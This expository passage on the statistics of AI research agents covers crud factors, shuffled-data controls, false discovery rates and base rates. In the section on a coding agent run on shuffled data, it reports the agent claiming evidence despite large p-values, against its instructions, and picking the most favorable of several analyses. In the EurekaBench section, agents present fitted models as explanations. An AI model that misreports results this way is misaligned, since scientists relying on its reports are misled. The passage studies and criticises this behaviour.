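A theory with no connection to the facts thus passes about one time in three, not one time in twenty. If a true theory would pass 80% of the time, passing multiplies the odds in the theory's favor by about 2.4. Treating 5% as the chance that an unfounded theory passes would give a factor of 16. More data raise the pass rate of unfounded theories. With a large enough sample, the test detects a difference whenever the theory predicts its direction correctly, which an unfounded theory does half the time.

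The 0.30 was an assumption, and many fields probably have weaker background correlations. But even at a correlation of 0.10, a two-sided test on about 800 people rejects the null 80% of the time. Meehl limited the argument to observational data, including experiments whose result depends on a trait the subjects brought with them, so it does not apply to fully randomized experiments like the shop's. The tables that POPPER searched are large and mostly observational, so the argument applies to many of its tests.

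### Why shuffled data hide the problem

Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's Type-I error rate on tables whose columns they had shuffled. In the tissue example, shuffling gene A's column randomly reassigns its values among the samples. This removes both the correlation between A and B and its cause, the correlation between A and the share of T cells. The test rejects the null 5% of the time on the shuffled table and 95% of the time on the real one, although gene A is irrelevant to B in both. Someone who looked only at the shuffled results would conclude that the method was sound.

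A limit on the Type-I error rate has to hold in every case where the null is true. The null that gene A does not regulate gene B is true if the two are unrelated, but it can also be true when T cells, decayed samples or a change of chemical kit link them. Shuffling produces only the first case. POPPER's measured error rate of 8.2% on the IL-2 hypotheses therefore applies only when there is no confounding, and it sets no limit on the rate when there is. The shuffled copies that Rewolinski and colleagues used to test GPT-5.2-Codex have the same limitation.

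Shuffled data are still useful for catching an agent that miscalculates p-values, reads too much into noise or keeps trying analyses until one is significant. To expose confounding, an evaluator has to keep the data intact and change the hypothesis being tested. Huang and colleagues had a laboratory screen suited to this, but used it only to find genes that regulate IL-2. They could also have run POPPER on the unshuffled tables with genes for which the screen found no effect. Screens miss some regulators, so the resulting error rate would be imperfect, but it would include the errors a biologist would face when using POPPER on real data.

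### Wrong sign, wrong size

Suppose gene A does influence B. The claim that A regulates B still doesn't specify whether A raises or lowers B, or by how much. A company developing a drug that blocks gene A needs to know both.

POPPER's arithmetic tracks neither, because it starts from p-values, and a two-sided p-value does not show whether an effect is positive or negative. If gene A correlates positively with B in one table and negatively in another, each with a p-value of 0.01, the two e-values of 5 multiply to 25 and POPPER rejects the null. Strictly speaking, this is not an error, because the null is that A has no influence on B at all. But a biologist who saw both results would suspect that something other than regulation explained them.

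Even a single significant estimate can have the wrong sign or be far too large. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines a measure of each error. The Type S error rate is the probability that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. Both depend on power. The table applies these definitions to normally distributed estimates tested at the 0.05 level. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

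| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | about 1 in a million | 1.1 |
| 2 | about 50% | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 4.5% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 19% | 8 |

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. When the true effect is much smaller than that, the only significant estimates are ones that chance has inflated, and some of them point the wrong way. In the shop's test, the observed gap has to be at least about 0.6 percentage points to be significant. If the green button really raised the purchase rate by 0.2 points, any significant estimate in its favor would be at least about three times the true effect.

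The bottom row comes from a real case. In 2007 Kanazawa reported, from a sample of 2,972 people, that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Gelman and Carlin found in earlier research that most effects on the ratio of girls to boys range from less than 0.3 to about 2 percentage points, and that famine or poverty can shift it by about 3. They considered 1 point a generous guess for attractiveness. But in a sample of this size, only an observed gap of at least 6.5 points could be significant. If the true gap were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be 8 times too large on average. If the true gap were 0.3 points, it would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and be about 25 times too large on average.

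If the crud factor is real, attractive and unattractive parents surely differ at least slightly in their share of daughters, so the null of no difference is false. By the standard definition, rejecting it is a true discovery, even though the reported gap of 8 points is almost certainly wrong.

Significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate effects, while large samples yield accurate estimates of effects that may be trivial or come from a confounder. A testing agent that reports only rejections hides both problems. Reporting each estimate with its standard error would at least let readers compare the effect with what earlier research makes plausible.

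### Measurements made by a language model

Agents often analyze text, and they can use a language model to label it. The labels then stand in for what the claim is about. Suppose an agent tests whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, when the true share is 30% of sentences in both. The model labels all of these statements correctly, but it also mislabels 10% of the remaining Conservative sentences as right-wing, perhaps because of their vocabulary, and only 2% of the remaining Labour sentences. It therefore counts 37% for the Conservatives and 31.4% for Labour. With 1,000 sentences from each party, a test gives a p-value of about 0.008. The test correctly rejects the null that the labeled shares are equal, but the claim that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of these statements is false, even though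 the model labeled about 96% of the sentences correctly.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labeling errors change a study's conclusion. They gathered 37 labeling tasks from the social sciences, including this one about manifestos, and drew up 2,361 hypotheses to test with the labels. They tested each hypothesis at the 0.05 level with human labels, which they treated as the truth, and then with labels from each of 18 language models.

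| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Significant, but wrong sign | Average error in effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they showed one. Weighting the two groups equally, Baumann and colleagues estimate the risk of a wrong conclusion at about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

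Random labels led to far fewer false positives than GPT-4o's labels. Random errors affect both groups alike and mostly blur real differences, but a capable model's errors can differ systematically between the groups, as in the manifesto example. A tiny p-value doesn't make the conclusions much safer either. Baumann and colleagues found the most errors near the 0.05 threshold, but even highly significant results could be false positives.

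The tests on human labels are also estimates, and some of the disagreements come from borderline cases where a slightly different sample of human labels would also have changed the result. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably label more accurately, but better accuracy does not remove the problem. On one task, labels with an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

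Human labels protect against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without statistical correction. Methods that correct for the model's errors brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Claims tested by intervention

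The surest way to check a causal claim is to change the supposed cause and see whether the outcome changes. This is slow and expensive in a laboratory but easy in a simulated world. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, tests agents in 15 such worlds. Each imitates a real dataset, for example on hospital patients or online shoppers, with 53 to 65 variables and between 1 and 10 million rows. Together, the worlds contain 351 planted causal mechanisms, along with decoys, which are variables that correlate with a cause because a third variable influences both, but have no effect on the outcome.

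An agent receives a table and has to work out what affects a named outcome. It might claim that customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. An evaluation program then sets the variable to the values in the claim, recalculates everything that depends on it, and measures how the outcome changes in 60,000 simulated cases. The claim counts as supported if its form, direction and conditions are right and the effect it states is within 10% of the measured effect.

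Claiming an effect for the variables most correlated with the outcome produced practically no supported claims. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 31%, and HypAgent, which the researchers built for the task, scored 47%. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so stronger models might do better. Under the strict 10% rule, an agent that found a true cause but put its effect at 5 points instead of 6 would also get no credit, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the claims were about decoys.

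HypAgent missed 172 of the planted mechanisms. In 53 cases it never found the right variable. In the other 119 it found the variable but got the form of the relationship wrong (87 cases) or its size wrong (32 cases). With a million rows, any real association is easy to detect, and most of the failures came after detection.

HypAgent has a step for this later work. The step looks for conditions under which the effect changes, adjusts for the 12 variables most correlated with the supposed cause, and drops a claim if the adjusted effect is 2 percentage points or less. Without this step, the share of supported claims fell from 47% to 16%.

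### Prediction without explanation

A claim like "gene A regulates phenotype B" is also supposed to explain something, and a model can predict data well without doing so. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) tests agents on both, using 26 research problems from six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. Each problem starts with a puzzling observation. The agent can run simulated experiments for up to four hours and must then submit a mechanism, both as a written explanation and as a program that makes predictions. The predictions are scored on new data, and AI judges check the mechanisms against 306 expert-written questions about what a good explanation should reveal.

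| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insight | Problems on which the mechanism broke a basic constraint of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists' published work | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists' mechanisms but explained much less. Experts who read some of the logs found that the agents treated fitting the observations as explaining them. In a problem about how a worm searches for food, one agent adjusted the strength of the connections between neurons until its model matched the target response, then presented the result as the mechanism. In a problem about a fusion reactor, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that an effect might come from a numerical setting in the simulator, but did not change the setting to find out.

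The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because Geng and colleagues based many of the questions on what human scientists had already found, and an agent gets no credit for a different insight. But the judges may have been too generous to the agents, as some of the expert reviews suggested. On at least ten problems, every agent proposed a mechanism that conflicted with basic knowledge in the field, and these broken constraints don't depend on which insights the experts had in mind.

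### Rejection as a screen

One reply is that a rejection was only meant to pick out hypotheses that deserve a closer look. Huang and colleagues call POPPER an initial step towards automated discovery and present it as a way to direct research resources toward plausible hypotheses. *Searching for What Matters* likewise describes HypAgent's output as candidates for further investigation. On this view, a rejection doesn't need to separate true hypotheses from false ones, as long as someone investigates the candidates afterward.

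The reply holds if the next step tests the premises the screen assumed. Switching off gene A in T cells and measuring IL-2 does this, but checking the correlation in another set of tissue samples does not, because T cells would produce it there too. The screen must also pass true claims more often than false ones, by a useful margin. POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected true nulls almost as often as false ones, so it would hardly shorten a biologist's list. A test that mostly detects the crud factor has the same weakness, and its low error rate on shuffled data doesn't reveal it.

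Finally, the people or programs that receive the result have to treat it as provisional. The FDA's warning about prenatal tests concerned screening results that some people had acted on as if they were diagnoses. It is easy to make the same mistake with a research agent. If no scientist steps in, DiscoveryAgent can base further tests on a confounded correlation in its memory before anyone has done the experiment that would expose the confounding.

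## When every tested hypothesis is null

In some searches, every null hypothesis that an agent tests is true, so the base rate is 0 and no rejection can be correct. This case is called the complete null. Liu built 110 such cases with simulated investment returns. An agent can also encounter one by accident, for example by screening a thousand compounds against a protein that none of them affects, or by searching a data file that contains only instrument noise.

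### How many rejections to expect

If each test rejects a true null with probability exactly α, then *m* tests of true nulls produce *m*α rejections on average, even if the tests depend on one another. For example, the system imagined by Sargsyan would report an average of 100 false findings after a night of 2,000 tests at the 0.05 level.

The spread around the average depends on how the tests are related. If they are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 10, so on most nights the agent makes between 80 and 120 false findings. If the agent has unwittingly written 2,000 versions of a single hypothesis and tests them all on the same data, every test gives the same result. The agent then rejects nothing on 19 nights out of 20 and rejects all 2,000 on the other night, which still averages 100 false findings a night.

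When every tested hypothesis is null, each test avoids a false rejection with probability 1 − α, so *m* independent tests all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^*m*. The chance of at least one false rejection is therefore 1 − (1 − α)^*m*. At an α of 0.05, this is about 23% for five tests and more than 99% for a hundred. The formula assumes independence, but the chance never exceeds *m*α even when the tests are dependent.

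A stricter threshold reduces the number of false findings but does not increase the share of findings that are true. If the agent lowers α to 0.001, it should expect two rejections a night instead of 100, but any rejection will still be false. More data would not help either, because it increases power, which only matters when some null is false.

### A proportion of 0 or 1

Under the complete null, every rejection is false, so *V* equals *R*. The false discovery proportion is therefore 0 if a run rejects nothing and 1 if it rejects anything, whether one hypothesis or fifty.

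Averaging the two values over repeated runs gives the false discovery rate:

FDR = 0 × P(*R* = 0) + 1 × P(*R* ≥ 1) = P(*R* ≥ 1)

When every tested hypothesis is null, every rejection is false, so *V* equals *R* and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg proved this equality when they introduced the FDR. A 5% FDR limit therefore caps the probability that an agent reports any discovery at 5%, but it doesn't limit the proportion of reported discoveries that are false, which is always 100%.

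Many readers want a different number, the average share of false discoveries in those runs that made a discovery. Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, calls this the positive false discovery rate, or pFDR, and defines it as the expected value of *V*/*R* given that *R* is greater than 0. The two rates differ by one factor:

FDR = pFDR × P(*R* > 0)

When every null hypothesis is true, the pFDR is always 1. Benjamini and Hochberg considered this quantity but decided against using it because no procedure that ever rejects a hypothesis can guarantee a pFDR below 1 in every case. Storey argued that the false discovery rate should be 1 when all the nulls are true, and that runs without a significant result are of no interest.

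The probability of rejecting at least one hypothesis also matters when some hypotheses are not null. In Storey's example, a procedure holds the FDR at 0.1 but rejects something in only half of all runs. The pFDR, which is the expected share of false discoveries in runs that report any, can then be as high as 0.2.

Weller and colleagues tested 896 combinations of a genetic marker and a trait, rejected ten nulls at an FDR of 25%, and concluded that seven or eight of the ten should be real. Zaykin, Young and Westfall (2000), in *Using the False Discovery Rate Approach in the Genetic Dissection*, simulated the situation and called this interpretation wrong. Only two of the ten results were significant at a family-wise error rate of 5%. If those two were the only real effects, and a test had an 80% chance of detecting each, up to half of the discoveries would be false on average. With a single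 real effect, the test would need more than 99% power to keep the average share of false discoveries at 25%.

According to *Sample size and positive false discovery rate control for multiple testing*, the gap between the FDR and the positive FDR appears when the data cannot provide arbitrarily strong evidence against a null. An FDR limit is therefore easiest to misread with small samples and weak effects, both common in exploratory work.

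### A thousand runs on noise

If an agent runs once on each of 1,000 datasets that contain no signal, and in each run tests a hundred hypotheses with a procedure that holds the FDR at 5%, about 950 runs end with no discoveries and about 50 end with at least one. Every discovery is false, so the average false discovery proportion is (950 × 0 + 50 × 1)/1,000 = 0.05, which matches the 5% FDR.

A run that finds nothing has little to report, so a scientist may see only the 50 reports even if everyone is honest. Each report correctly states that the agent controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. All 50 are wrong, though the scientist might reasonably expect only two or three to be. Tightening the FDR limit to 1% would leave ten reports, all false.

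No single report would look suspicious. With independent tests and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, about 45 of the 50 would list one discovery, and most of the others would list two. A report of one discovery among a hundred hypotheses, with a small p-value and a correct statement about error control, looks just like the report a careful agent would write after finding one real effect.

### How to recognize the complete null

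Someone who can see every test, including those that found nothing, has a better chance of noticing that every hypothesis is null. The simplest check is to compare the share of tests that reject the null with α. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell a story that the statistician John Tukey used in a 1976 course at Princeton. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone.

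Tukey turned the comparison into a score. He subtracted α from the fraction of significant tests, multiplied by the square root of the number of tests, and divided by the square root of α(1 − α). A score of 2 or more suggests that the results are not all noise. The psychologist's score is −0.4. The online shop that rejected 125 of 1,000 nulls would score about 11, so some of its changes surely had an effect, although the score does not show which ones.

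A low score does not show that every hypothesis is null, because a few real effects can be hidden among the false rejections. Suppose 10 of 2,000 hypotheses are real and all ten have p-values below 0.001. At the 0.05 level the agent should expect about 110 rejections, compared with 100 if every hypothesis were null, and the score is only 1. At the 0.001 level it should expect 12 rejections instead of 2, and the score is about 7. Donoho and Jin therefore take the highest score over a range of thresholds. This maximum needs a cutoff above 2, because by their formula it is typically around 2 for 2,000 tests of pure noise.

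A histogram of all the p-values shows the same information. Exact p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under a true null, so if 2,000 of them came from the complete null, each of 20 equal bins would hold about 100, give or take 10, and the histogram would be flat. Real effects add a peak at the left edge. *Extracting quantitative genetic interaction phenotypes from matrix combinatorial RNAi* applies a related plot to 3,486 pairs of genes tested for interaction. The plot departs from the straight line expected under the complete null and suggests that 400 to 500 of the nulls are false.

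Other shapes point to a fault in the tests. *A field-wide assessment of differential expression profiling by high-throughput sequencing*, a survey of gene-activity studies, classes a histogram as uniform only if no bin is higher than chance would allow after correcting for the number of bins. In the 20-bin example, the limit would be roughly 130 p-values per bin. The survey separates peaks at the left edge from peaks at the right edge, in the middle or at both ends. Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert (2018), in *p-Value Histograms*, use such irregular shapes to diagnose problems in biological experiments.

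An invalid test can also produce a peak on the left of the histogram. Sargsyan compared two ways of testing whether one machine-learning model beats another, in 4,000 trials where neither model was better. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' results to see how large a gap chance produces, rejected 4.9% of the time at the 0.05 level. A common t-test rejected 37% of the time because it treated overlapping slices of the same data as independent. An agent that used the t-test on 2,000 true nulls would report about 740 discoveries, and both the rejection rate and the histogram would look as they do when many effects are real.

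Only a negative control, in which the evaluator deliberately makes every tested hypothesis null, distinguishes this case from one with real effects. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who asked investigators four centuries ago to check that a property is absent where it should be. They stress that the control must run through the entire analysis, including the step that selects what to report.

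In their example, a convincing result appears 90% of the time when an effect is real and 2% of the time when it is not, so it is 45 times as likely with a real effect as without one. If the agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of a convincing result from noise rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 3 at most. An evaluator who ran only the winning analysis on noise would measure 2% and overstate the evidence at least fifteenfold.

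### A coding agent on shuffled data

The shuffled-data experiment by Rewolinski and colleagues was a control of this kind. Its eleven datasets come from BLADE, a benchmark built on published studies, and the questions include whether football players with dark skin receive more red cards. The coding agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, was free to choose how to analyze the data and returned a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

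Besides shuffling the columns, the team made five changes to both the real and the shuffled versions that should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, scrambled the column names, opened the question with a confident statement that the answer was yes, or opened it with a confident statement that the answer was no. Each change accounts for 20 of the 100 runs on each version of a dataset.

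The Yes check repeatedly resamples the 100 scores to test, at a 0.05 threshold, whether the average score on real data is above 50 by more than chance would explain. The Overlap check measures how much the score distributions on real and shuffled data overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
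|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do players with dark skin get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
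| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkey groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
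| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported for the last six datasets. For five of these, the agent's average answer on the real data was a clear no. But the agent answered yes in at least one real-data run on each of the eleven datasets, so the danger is in trusting a single run.

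Failing both checks does not prove that a dataset contains no signal. The questions about affairs and dyslexia are about an effect in one direction, but the fitted relationships run the other way, so when the team simulated data from those relationships, a stronger signal lowered the agent's score. The school dataset is borderline. The agent's score averaged 17 on noise and 56 on the real data, so it clearly responded to something, but its scores on the real data varied so much that the overlap exceeded the cutoff. The mortgage result passes only narrowly, because its p-value of 0.023 on the Yes check would fail if the team divided the 0.05 threshold by the eleven datasets they checked.

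On the shuffled data the average score was always in the "no" range, between 7 and 32, so the agent said yes to noise only occasionally. Its explanations in those cases show that it sometimes misread p-values. On a shuffled copy of the affairs data, 24.7% of people with children and 25.7% of people without had had an affair. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but it wrote that the data provided evidence of a link and scored the question 80. It had instructions to answer no when a relationship was not statistically significant.

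In other runs the agent tried several analyses and based its answer on the most favorable one. With shuffled data on the nut-cracking chimpanzees, it found no effect of age or of help from another animal, and a simple linear model showed no effects. A different model gave a p-value of 0.012 for sex, and the agent reported "a weak yes" with a score of 60. Three independent tests of true nulls at the 5% level produce at least one significant result 14% of the time, and choosing between models raises that rate further.

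The shuffled data on children's choices gave the agent even more chances to find a false positive. It tested the effect of age and of eight sites on two outcomes. Age had no significant effect on either outcome, and site had none on the first, but several sites differed significantly on the second, and the agent scored the question 70. A standard regression compares each site with the same baseline site, so if chance makes the baseline unusual, several comparisons become significant together. The significant differences may therefore all come from one chance fluctuation.

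An agent's confidence is a poor guide to how an analysis compares with repeats of it. When a second agent reviewed each analysis and predicted how many of 100 repeat analyses would score higher, its predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Repeating the analysis works better, though it takes more computation. Most datasets reached a stable classification within five to ten runs, but the mortgage data needed about 100. Two or three runs can make the Yes check misleading, because if all of them happen to score above 50, every resample does too and the p-value comes out near 0.0001.

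Human analysts also disagree. In an earlier project, 29 teams analyzed the red-card data, and 76% of their reports amounted to a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. BLADE's datasets come from published research, so the agent may have seen some of the answers in training, and the team tested mainly one agent. The false positives from Liu's newer agents suggest that the problem persists.

### Is any null exactly true?

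Tukey and the psychologist Jacob Cohen objected that a null of exactly zero effect is practically never true. Any two treatments differ in some decimal place, and with enough data a test will detect the difference. If so, the complete null never happens outside a simulation. Every rejection is then a true discovery, the false discovery rate is always 0, and a limit on Type-I errors protects against errors that do not occur. Meehl's crud factor makes this a serious objection for observational data.

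However, some nulls are exactly true. If a bug makes the online shop show everyone the blue button, the visitors assigned to "green" and "blue" have the same true purchase rate, and any significant difference is a false positive. Shuffled data are another case.

An effect that is tiny compared with the noise produces almost the same test results as no effect. Suppose an agent tests 2,000 hypotheses whose true effects are all positive and equal to a tenth of a standard error. At the 0.05 level it will reject about 102 nulls, compared with 100 if every null were true. All 102 count as true discoveries, yet about 39 have the wrong sign, and every significant estimate is at least 19 times the true effect in magnitude. Cohen and Tukey's point changes how we label these rejections but does not make them more useful to a scientist.

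One reply is to test a null that could be true, such as an interval null, which states that the effect is smaller than some minimum that matters. Suppose the shop needs a lift of more than 0.2 percentage points to justify a redesign. With its observed lift of 0.7 points, the shop can reject the null of no difference. But against the null that the lift is at most 0.2 points, the one-sided p-value is about 0.058, so the shop would not reject at the 0.05 level. With interval nulls, the complete null becomes realistic, since it only requires that none of the tested effects is large enough to matter. In that case all rejections are again false, and their expected number is at most *m*α.

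Rewolinski and colleagues tried a version of this with their coding agent. They replaced the shuffled data with simulated data in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation in the outcome, and required the agent's answers on the real data to be distinguishable from its answers on the simulated data. The red-card and mortgage datasets, which had passed both checks, no longer did. For these two, the agent's average answer was already yes when the signal was 1%, so a yes on the real data could not show a stronger relationship.

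Another reply is to keep the null at zero but count only wrong signs as errors. A valid two-sided test at the 0.05 level picks the wrong direction at most 2.5% of the time, and the rate is highest when the effect is barely different from zero. Over 2,000 tests, that allows up to 50 wrong directions on average. The agent with the tiny effects reports 39, which is within this limit but is 38% of its reported discoveries.

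## How the base rate sets the share of true discoveries

In most searches, some of the hypotheses the agent tests are true and the rest are false. The share that are true matters as much as the quality of the tests. If two agents have the same Type-I error rate and the same power, but one tests a larger share of true hypotheses, 94% of its discoveries can be true compared with 14% of the other's.

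### The formula

An agent tests *m* hypotheses with a base rate of π. Then π*m* of the nulls are false, and the agent rejects each of them with a probability equal to the power, which makes π*m* × power true discoveries on average. The other (1 − π)*m* nulls are true. The agent rejects each of those with probability α, which adds (1 − π)*m* × α false rejections. Dividing the true discoveries by all the rejections cancels *m* and leaves the share of true discoveries:

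PPV = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

For the online shop, with a base rate of 10%, the share of true discoveries is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. The α in the formula must be the actual rate at which the tests reject true nulls, which is higher than the intended rate if the p-values are invalid and lower if the method is conservative.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

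PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × power / α

The shop's hypotheses start at odds of 1 to 9 of being true. A rejection multiplies those odds by the test's power divided by α, 0.8/0.05 = 16. The odds become 16 to 9, so again 64% of the discoveries are true. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) calls this multiplier the leverage of a test. Controlling Type-I error limits only the α in the multiplier. The odds before the test depend on where the hypotheses came from, not on the test.

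The table applies the formula to tests with 80% power. The last two columns show the share of true discoveries if the agent had unlimited data, and if it used an α of 0.005 instead of 0.05.

| Base rate | True discoveries per 10,000 tests | False rejections per 10,000 tests | Share true | Share true, unlimited data | Share true, α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 95% | 99% |
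| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 69% | 95% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 51% | 89% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 17% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% | 2% | 14% |

From row to row, the number of true rejections falls sharply while the number of false ones hardly changes. The two are equal when π = α/(α + power), and below that base rate most rejections are false. The threshold is 5.9% for these tests and would be 12.5% if their power were only 35%.

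At an α of 0.05 and 80% power, at least 54% of the tested hypotheses have to be true for 95% of the findings to be true.

More data helps little, because power cannot exceed 100%. Pollanen notes that at a base rate of 10% and an α of 0.05, no sample size can lift the share of true discoveries above 69%. Lowering α helps much more, but a typical test needs about 70% more data to keep 80% power at an α of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Geneticists who scan the whole genome adopted an α of 0.00000005. In Pollanen's illustration, with one true association per 100,000 tested and 80% power, 99.4% of their discoveries would be true.

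A low base rate also makes non-rejections look more informative than they are. With a base rate of 10% and 35% power, Pollanen calculates that 93% of non-rejections are correct, compared with 44% of rejections, and calls the non-rejections more informative. But 90% of the nulls were true before anyone ran a test, so a non-rejection raises the probability that a null is true by only three percentage points, while a rejection raises the probability of a real effect from 10% to 44%.

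### POPPER on a benchmark and in a gene screen

For IL-2 hypotheses, Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's Type-I error rate as 8.2% on shuffled data and its power as 58.0%. A rejection by POPPER therefore multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by about 7. The benchmark contains 20 true hypotheses and 50 nulls, so on average POPPER should make 11.6 true discoveries and 4.1 false ones. About 74% of its discoveries would then be true.

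That 74% holds only for a list in which two in seven genes are right, a mix the benchmark's builders chose. A company looking for new regulators of IL-2 might instead screen all of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins. If 1% of them regulate IL-2, POPPER would find 116 of the 200 regulators and wrongly report 1,624 other genes. Only about 7% of its discoveries would be true, even with the same error rate and power as on the benchmark. The measured error rate varied between runs by a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. Shuffling also removes confounding, so the error rate on real data could well be higher.

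The table repeats the calculation for other versions and for CodeGen, the plain code-writing agent.

| Agent | Error rate | Power | Power divided by error rate | Share true, benchmark | Share true, gene screen | True regulators found, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.2% | 58.0% | 7.1 | 74% | 7% | 116 |
| POPPER with o1 | 3.1% | 33.6% | 10.8 | 81% | 10% | 67 |
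| CodeGen | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0 | 74% | 7% | 28 |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% | 83.5% | 1.1 | 30% | 1% | 167 |

For a given base rate, the share of discoveries that are true depends only on the ratio of the tests' power to their error rate. POPPER and CodeGen have almost the same ratio, so their discoveries are about equally likely to be true, but POPPER makes four times as many. With Haiku, rejecting the null hypothesis raises the probability that a discovery is true only from 29% to 30% on the benchmark.

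A similar calculation works for a single gene if its e-value is read as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the hypothesis divided by their probability under the null. Not every e-value is a likelihood ratio, but POPPER's conversion formula, κ*p*^(κ−1), can be read as one because it is also the density of p-values under a particular alternative. With κ = 0.5, 22% of tests of real effects would give a p-value of 0.05 or less under that alternative. If real effects behave like that, an e-value of 10 multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 10.

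In the gene screen, the odds start at 1 to 99. An e-value of 10 turns them into 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Yet at an α of 0.1, an e-value of 10 is enough for POPPER to report the hypothesis as "True". The gene would need an e-value of 99 to have an even chance of being a regulator, and 1,881 to have a 95% chance.

### Are most published findings false?

Nobody observes the base rate directly, but in 1989 Branko Sorić worked out the largest share of false discoveries that a set of results allows without knowing it. Let *n* be the number of independent experiments and *r* the number of rejections. The worst case is that the tests had 100% power, because then the fewest real effects are needed to account for the rejections, and the most nulls are true. All *n* − *r* non-rejections must then come from true nulls. Since a true null escapes rejection with probability 1 − α, there are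 (*n* − *r*)/(1 − α) true nulls, and the tests wrongly rejected a fraction α of them. Dividing by *r* gives the bound:

Q_max = (*n*/*r* − 1) × α/(1 − α)

For the online shop, with 125 rejections in 1,000 tests, Sorić's upper bound on the share of discoveries that are false is 37%, and the actual share is 36%. For an agent that reports 100 discoveries after 2,000 tests at the 0.05 level, the bound is 100%. *Soric's Maximum False Discovery Rate* (2020), a Replication Index blog post, reports that fewer than 100 articles had cited Sorić's, although it influenced Benjamini and Hochberg, whose paper had more than 40,000 citations.

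*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) brought the argument to a wide audience. Its formula for PPV expresses the base rate as *R*, the ratio of true to absent relationships among those that a field tests. In one example, a team tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link to schizophrenia, with 60% power at the 0.05 level, and only ten of the variants are truly linked. The team should find about six of those ten, along with about 5,000 variants that have no link, so a significant variant has about a 0.12% chance of being truly linked.

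He then added bias, *u*, the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway, for example through selective reporting or flawed design. A *u* of 0.10 raises the false positive rate from 5% to 14.5%. Using assumed values for *R*, power and *u*, he calculated that a finding from a good randomized trial with a 50% chance of success beforehand is true about 85% of the time. For an exploratory epidemiological study with an *R* of 1:10, the figure is about 20%, even with good power. He concluded that a PPV above 50% is quite difficult to get.

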